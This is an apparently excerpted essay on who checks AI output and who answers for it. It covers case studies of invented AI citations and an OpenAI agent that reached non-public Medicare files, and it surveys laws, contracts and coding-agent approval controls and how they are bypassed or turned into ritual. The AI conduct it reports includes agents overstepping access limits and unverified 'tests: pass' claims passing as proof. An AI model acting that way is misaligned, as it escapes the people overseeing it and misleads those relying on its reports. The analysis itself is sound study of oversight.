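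Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented AI output in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission before using AI for research and to check the results fully. Reeves admitted that he had ignored the policy. The firm relied on whoever used AI to follow the policy, and nobody rechecked the citations before filing. After the case, the firm said it would add that check. It also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it.

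The prisoner's lawyers spotted the false citations. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not discipline the firm or the two lawyers who had not worked on the motions.

Cranford was blamed for a mistake that his supervisor introduced and that, by custom, he was not supposed to look for. In that respect he may resemble someone in a moral crumple zone, but he had access to a legal database and more than a day between receiving Reeves's changes to the second motion and filing it. Manasco concluded that even a spot check would have revealed the problem. It is less clear whether Cranford could have held back a motion that his supervisor had approved.

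### Footnotes treated as formatting

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT behind a welfare system. The system automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte's report cost A$440,000. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, it included references to academic works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

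An academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, whose questions reached the department seven weeks after the date on the report. According to letters that DEWR has released, the department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff also used it to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, which the firm called publishing-related tasks.

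Calling this work "publishing" may explain why nobody caught the errors. Someone who thinks of footnotes as layout has no reason to open the source when tidying them. But an AI tool asked to complete a reference may make up the missing title or page number.

The letters don't show who at Deloitte was supposed to check the references, and apparently nobody checked them. The department had the final say over publication, but it had bought the review as independent assurance of the welfare system and may have seen little reason to check the report again.

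A corrected reference may also fail to support the argument it is cited for. According to the journalist's questions, the report gave a real article the wrong title and cited it for a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone who only looked up the correct title would have missed this mismatch.

Deloitte apologised to the department (DEWR) at once, but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. It named AI as a likely cause in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR objected that nobody had told it this, and noted Deloitte's admission that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

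Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references and the summary of the court case but stood by its findings. The news site Region reports that the department published the corrected version on 3 October 2025. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that another corrected version replaced it in February 2026.

### Invented books in two newspapers

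In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer supplement that recommended books by real authors, but more than half of the books didn't exist (Fortune, 2025). A freelance writer had used AI to put the supplement together for King Features, which supplies ready-made articles to newspapers. He admitted that he hadn't checked the AI's output and told 404 Media, "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious" (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025).

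King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, and the company said the writer hadn't disclosed that he used it. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had no part in making the section. But the paper hadn't told readers that, and its chief executive called the omission unacceptable in a statement quoted in Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

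The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the writer assembled the supplement in February, about three months before publication, so a shortage of time can't explain why nobody at King Features or either newspaper discovered that the books were missing from every catalogue. A newspaper buys a supplement partly to avoid doing the work itself, and it would be wasteful for every buyer to repeat the same checks. But skipping those checks makes sense only if the supplier has done them. A newspaper could ask the supplier for the list of sources and check a few.

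King Features dropped the freelancer. The *Sun-Times* didn't charge subscribers for that edition, and the *Inquirer* removed the supplement from its publishing system.

### A warning sent to a public inbox

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records. In *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian computing professionals' magazine *Information Age* reconstructed what happened next from official emails and text messages. The date of the public announcement comes from Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

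| Date in Australia | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches the files | – |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 1.5 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | About 8 |
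| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 5 |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI had not detected the incident, so it had nothing to escalate. It found the incident while reviewing old training runs, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face.

The second delay was deliberate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Checking first is a natural instinct and spares the recipient false alarms, but OpenAI couldn't fix this weakness itself because it was in someone else's server. While OpenAI gathered facts, the people at Services Australia who could fix it didn't know they needed to.

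The email then went to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, where it arrived early on a Thursday. Staff found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox and started validating the report on Monday. A daily check may be adequate for most tips, but OpenAI could also have called a named official about this one, and the agency could have had a rule for telling national officials sooner.

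Kwon apologised and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. The Australian government set up a task force and began considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so a company that stayed silent might have avoided the hearing. Mandatory reporting could help counter that incentive to stay silent.

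### What recurs

In all four document cases, somebody handed over AI output without saying that AI had produced it. Wilner thought this put Copeland's colleagues at risk, and Copeland agreed that he should have told them. But disclosure would have helped only if they had then checked the citations. A colleague can also copy a citation wrongly without AI, and a check that depends on disclosure would miss that error.

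Rules about AI were not enough either. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from AI tools until they had been trained, but the AI output arrived by email from another firm. Butler Snow, Deloitte and King Features each had a policy that someone didn't follow. These rules governed how people used AI or what they disclosed, and they couldn't catch an error once someone had broken them. Looking up the references before release could have caught the errors.

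People also relied on the sender's reputation. The K&L Gates lawyers trusted a respected partner, Cranford trusted his supervisor, and the newspapers trusted an established supplier. This usually saves time and is probably harmless in most cases, but it fails when the sender is relying on the recipient to check the work, as Copeland was.

The first response to a reported error was sometimes too narrow. The lawyers in *Lacey* fixed only the two citations that Wilner had questioned. Deloitte first presented its errors as a transcription problem. Two false citations are evidence about how the whole document was made, and a reader who finds them has probably checked only a few of its references. The better response is to stop using the document and check every reference in it.

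### Blame after the event

Faced with similar failures, Wilner made the firms pay and spared the lawyers, while Manasco punished three lawyers and released the firm. Bovens preferred judging people individually, and Manasco could do so because the lawyers' accounts established who had drafted, edited and signed each motion. In *Lacey*, the statements also show who did what, but no one had clearly assigned the cite-checking. Copeland accepted blame as the most senior lawyer, "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not", which doesn't show that it was his job when the brief went out.

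The people giving these accounts also had reasons to shape them. The lawyers faced sanctions, Reeves asked the judge not to punish his colleagues, and King Features had customers to keep. Even an honest witness may remember more checking than took place, as pilots did in Mosier and Skitka's experiments.

### The failures nobody hears about

By July 2025 there were at least 234 known court cases worldwide involving false AI citations, 144 of them in the United States, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). No comparable count exists of filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Manasco argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. That may be right, but the number could also rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each has become more careful.

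Published cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, and lawyers have opponents who are paid to look for mistakes. No opponent is checking the consultancy's heat-pump report for a wrong growth rate, so the manufacturer might build its factory, lose money and attribute the loss to the weather. The five cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common or do the most damage.

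Published failures also can't show how much an unchecked handover raises the risk, because the same habits may be common in work that turned out well. *Johnson v. Dunn* is a rare case that includes evidence about that other work. Butler Snow paid another law firm to examine what the lawyers involved had filed in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court since April 2023. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones. Reeves said he had used AI for citations only in the two motions, so the result doesn't show how reliable AI is. It does suggest that the group's custom of trusting whoever added a citation had produced no invented cases for about two years, so anyone judging the custom by its results would have seen little reason to change it.

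## Laws, professional rules and contracts on who must check and who answers

In *Lacey* and *Johnson*, the judges had to establish after the event who should have checked the citations. Laws, professional rules and contracts can specify in advance who must check AI output and who answers for it. These texts don't include the error counts needed to show whether assigning those duties reduces errors.

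### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The consultancy's heat-pump report falls under neither annex, but a tool that ranked its job applicants would normally be high-risk. Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that nothing in the classification makes AI coding agents high-risk.

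Article 14 is mainly about how the provider designs the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But being able to override a system is different from having to check it, and a hiring tool could have a good override button that nobody uses.

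Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. At the consultancy, this would rule out an overseer who can only comment in the margin. It wouldn't settle whether she gets one hour or five, unless "support" includes time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* suggests that how closely people followed their instructions will matter if a system causes harm. That could encourage firms to document procedures, which is easier than showing that anyone understood the output.

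The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a hierarchy, since either person can block action on the match.

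The second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. That seems likely here, because both see the same blurred image and know that the system picked this face.

The word "separately" also leaves open whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. According to the accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. The recital also allows the system's logs to serve as the record of both checks. Such a log would show two confirmations, but not whether either person compared the faces. It could still be useful for research, because an agency that later established which matches were false could count how many the second person had stopped after the first let them through.

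As the text on Mishcon de Reya's site shows, the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could cover many of the cases in which a false match does the most harm, because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems.

None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Nobody can yet measure their effect on errors, but organisations could use the delay to record a baseline error count.

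### Supervising lawyers and AI agents

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how American lawyers' existing professional duties apply to AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state has its own binding rules. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises the association's guidance as requiring competent use, confidentiality, supervision and appropriate verification.

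Under the opinion, managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to ensure people follow them. Lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. Butler Snow had such a policy when it filed the motions in *Johnson*, so supervision matters as much as having a policy.

The association's model rules also bind a junior lawyer who acts on a supervisor's instructions, unless the supervisor has reasonably resolved an arguable question of professional duty. Whether a cited case exists is not an arguable question, so by this standard Cranford could not leave his supervisor's citations unchecked just because that was the group's custom.

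For other work, the opinion lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. That is sensible if the smaller set is big enough. If she checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or almost 60 wrong summaries among 1,000 contracts. The test is also weak evidence of how the tool will handle contracts of a different kind, or how its next version will perform.

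In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents, under which organisations choose checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's actions. Human accountability is one of the framework's four pillars, and Farrag and Saber note that the framework adapts human approval to counter automation bias. A checkpoint before an agent emails the heat-pump report to the client would give the manager a chance to stop the email, but she would still have to open the report's sources to find the wrong growth rate.

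### What the terms of coding tools leave to the user

Most firms that use AI also have a contract with its provider. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by topic, such as who owns the output and who is liable for it.

Providers generally pass any rights they have in the output to users, and leave users responsible for whether it is correct and legal to use. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms put use of its services "solely at your own risk" and cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid. If the consultancy had used a cheap subscription on those terms and lost €20,000 over a wrong figure, it would probably recover very little from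 the provider.

Some terms also make the user cover the provider's losses. JetBrains, for example, requires users to defend it against claims over their inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off relevant citation, filtering or safety features. That condition gives customers a reason to use these features, but they can leave citations switched on without ever opening one.

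Treude observes that the terms treat work delegated to an agent as though the user had done it with an ordinary tool, so the user is equally responsible whether the software completed one line or rewrote forty files overnight. Software developers may never see these obligations, because the terms usually appear at account creation and rarely in the product itself. At the consultancy, the partner might accept the terms without telling the researcher that the firm must do all the checking.

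### Two questions about a check

Contracts cover output in general, while a software platform controls particular steps, such as who can approve a change. Farrag and Saber compared the two. In August 2026, they archived 121 documents (107 after removing duplicates), including the documentation for four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They also collected documentation for the platform controls that apply to the agents' work and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

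They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, producing and approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automatic checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. At each event they looked for documentation on five dimensions of accountability. The table shows what they found for the approval of a change written by Copilot.

| Dimension | Question | Documented answer |
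|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do it? | A person other than the one who gave Copilot the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under whose name? | That other person |
| Verification | Must someone check, and who does the checking? | Copilot can't approve its own change |
| Consequence | Does the provider or the user answer for the output? | The user |
| Record | What evidence remains? | A log entry that someone submitted a review |

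Governance frameworks often describe oversight on a single scale, from a person approving every action to a system running without human involvement. Farrag and Saber found a product that didn't fit this scale, so they considered separately whether the tool requires a check before it proceeds and whether a person performs that check.

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
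|---|---|---|
| The tool waits for it | Someone must approve each deployment through Devin's hosting feature | Cursor's agent approves low-risk changes |
| The tool doesn't wait | Claude Code's documentation advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on every pull request |

Requiring a human check doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the work. By default, GitHub doesn't run automatic workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with the right permissions clicks a button. The documentation advises that person to read the code first, but they can click the button without doing so.

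Of the 18 checking mechanisms the two researchers tabulated, 15 make the tool wait. For 13 of those, users can switch the mechanism on or off, or some users may be allowed to bypass it. The documentation states the default setting for only six of the 15. So a manager who reads that a platform "supports required approvals" still needs to find out whether her own project requires them.

### A product that approves changes for the user

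Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it. Cursor also offers an agent that can evaluate a code change and approve it. The customer sets approval criteria and a maximum level of risk, and the agent rates each pull request and approves those that meet the criteria. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person's attention. The documentation warns that the agent doesn't replace a full code review.

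Farrag and Saber don't call this a contradiction. Under ordinary contract principles, someone can delegate a task and remain responsible for it, as the consultancy's partner does when the researcher checks the figures. They are concerned that an approval looks much the same in the record whether a person or Cursor's agent made the judgement. GitHub's log has a field for marking an AI agent, but it is unclear from the documentation whether the field would mark approvals made through a team's shared automation account.

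The arrangement is no longer unique to Cursor. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's review tool approve pull requests. The setting is off by default.

Even when a person approves a change, the record may not show what they checked. Farrag and Saber found no document in their collection that describes a record showing that the user had carried out the duty to verify. According to its documentation, GitHub's log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or a comment, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that nobody could establish from the published record, seven months later, who endorsed a change. That seems too strong, because the page for a pull request normally continues to show who approved it. But that page wouldn't show what the person had checked, and neither would the researcher's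 initials in the consultancy's tracker.

The contracts don't fill the gap, because none of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in its software sense. "Approval", for instance, appears only in connection with things like settlements and payment methods. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output. The three documents for large business customers that the researchers searched contain no such duty, though one might still arise from general law. Anthropic states a duty to check in both its consumer and its business terms, so not all providers leave it out of business contracts.

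The study is a preprint. Claims that something is undocumented are hard to get right, and when other readers tested eight of the study's, they refuted five. The finding about missing verification records is the same kind of claim. Further readings of the relevant pages supported it, but a page outside the collection could still disprove it. The classification of checks looks more reliable, because a second person who had not seen the original labels agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Both disagreements concerned the same mechanism. The study covers only documentation, so it cannot show whether a team keeps better records than its tool provides or switches off every check that the documentation recommends.

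### The objection that oversight only moves the blame

Critics of human oversight doubt that naming a responsible person does much good. Their argument, assembled from several works, goes like this:

1. Laws and contracts make a person or an organisation check AI output and answer for it.
2. The people who do the checking often lack the time, information or authority to find the errors.
3. When an error gets through, they are blamed anyway.
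4. So the assignment moves blame without removing errors, and it may encourage organisations to use systems that they should have rejected.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do the oversight such policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who has the final say. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show that the proposed oversight works.

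The trials with professionals support a weaker version of his claim about ability. Human checkers missed most of the errors in replies to patients but caught most of those in dictated notes. So oversight can work, but a policy that only requires it does not ensure that it will.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* is a more radical argument about lack of time. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, define such a vacuum as a decision for which nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They expect one to arise when five conditions hold:

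- AI agents can produce decisions faster than people can verify them.
- A person must formally approve each decision.
- Nobody is responsible for a whole batch of decisions.
- The organisation values speed over careful checking.
- Authority attaches to individual decisions rather than to the system.

Suppose the researcher has 35 hours a week and needs five to check each report, so she can verify seven. If the tool writes 35, she has one hour for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that past some threshold she stops verifying and approves reports based on signals that are easy to check, such as a green tick from an automated test. They call this *ritual review*. If something goes wrong, she points to the test. The test may have relied on the agent's own statement that it had finished, and some programs accept the words "tests: pass" in that statement as proof that the tests ran.

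They also think more automated tests make the problem worse, because reviewers have more passing results to look at and no more time to read the code. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and reviewers in Rahman's survey said they relied less on tests when AI had written the code.

The threshold matters more for responsibility than for errors. With one hour per report, the researcher could still check the 12 riskiest of the 60 factual claims in each, and would catch some errors. As the number of reports rises, the share of errors she catches could fall gradually rather than suddenly. Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is more convincing on responsibility, since it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for all 35 reports. But even if nobody understood every decision, her checks could still have stopped some errors.

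They see three options. A firm can produce fewer decisions, make someone responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system, or accept liability as an organisation and give the system the authority to act. They argue that better tools and training would not fully solve the problem, because agents could always produce more work than people can check. Any fixed staff has such a limit, but a consultancy that writes 20 reports a year may never reach it.

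Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same pressure in medicine. If an AI system lets a hospital examine many more scans, the doctor's formal responsibility stays the same, but she has less opportunity to exercise it. This depends on how the hospital uses the time saved, some of which could go to difficult images.

### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how operators can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although highly automated flying had given them little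 practice for that situation.

The contracts for coding tools carry a similar risk. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while the terms make the user answer for the output. Farrag and Saber consider this consistent with Elish's account. But the "user" in a contract is usually a firm, so the contract alone doesn't show which employee will take the blame. The firm can protect its employees by accepting the loss itself, as the two law firms had to do in *Lacey*, or it can dismiss the employee who approved the output.

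Elish's account is also about unfairness rather than the number of errors. If fear made the researcher check more carefully, a firm that blamed her unfairly could have fewer errors than one that treated her fairly. But blaming her seems likely to hide the cause, because a manager who has found a culprit has less reason to notice that the schedule allowed one hour for five hours of work.

### When a named person helps

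Even if all of this is right, a named person with real authority, time and information is better than nobody. She can stop a bad report, and people can warn her directly instead of writing to a public inbox, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Mao and colleagues' standard is that at least one person must have both control and understanding. Meeting it requires giving someone that authority, time and information, rather than just a title.

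The Berlin experiments offer some support, since people who expected individual feedback kept up their checking on a shared task. But naming one person could lead everybody else to stop looking, so the researcher's colleagues should still report any errors they see.

This reply doesn't fully answer Green, because the agency or firm could sometimes decide not to use the system at all, rather than use it with or without a named overseer. If AI-written reports are safe only after five hours of checking, and the consultancy won't pay for five hours, putting the researcher's name on the reports doesn't help. It would be better to write fewer reports with AI, or to restrict the tool to claims she can check quickly.

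### Moving responsibility along with the work

A firm might prefer to buy the finished work from another company and let that company answer for it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that whether it can do so depends on two conditions. *Verification cost* is what it takes to establish that the output is correct and defensible. *Responsibility transferability* is how far a contract, insurance or professional rules allow another party to take over the obligation to stand behind the output. If the output is easy to check and responsibility can be transferred, a firm can buy the task as a component. If either condition fails, the organisation that must defend the result should keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off.

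For instance, the consultancy could buy a service that copies figures from government tables, because the researcher can compare a sample with the originals and the supplier can guarantee a level of accuracy. The consultancy shouldn't outsource the recommendation to enter the market on the same terms, because checking it takes expert judgement and the manufacturer hired the consultancy to answer for it. Hydari and Muzaffar call buying the figures while keeping the recommendation in-house a *dual-track* strategy.

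Either condition can hold without the other. A lawyer remains responsible for a brief even if a supplier has correctly verified every citation. A warranty could make a supplier pay for errors that the buyer cannot easily detect. It would compensate the consultancy, but the wrong number would still reach the manufacturer. Newspapers that bought the invented summer reading list had a similar problem, since using an outside supplier did little to protect their reputations.

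The conditions can also change. Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to outsource more work as checking tools improve and as certification and insurance develop. Their example is automated investment advice, where firms worked within existing rules for advisers and staff at the American securities regulator explained what they expected of firms. A serious failure could reverse the trend by revealing that checking was harder than buyers had assumed. Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations but no measurements, so the consultancy can't use it to set a cost at which to stop outsourcing.

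Firms can also lose control of their own rules when agents take over tasks. Suppose the analyst tells the drafting agent to send the engineer only growth figures above 20%. The 14% figure then goes to the client without the engineer seeing it, and the escalation rule exists only in the analyst's prompt. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated work of finding, testing and updating such instructions *rule debt*. If the analyst leaves, the agent may keep applying his threshold, while the consultancy's RACI chart still shows the manager as accountable for what reaches the engineer.
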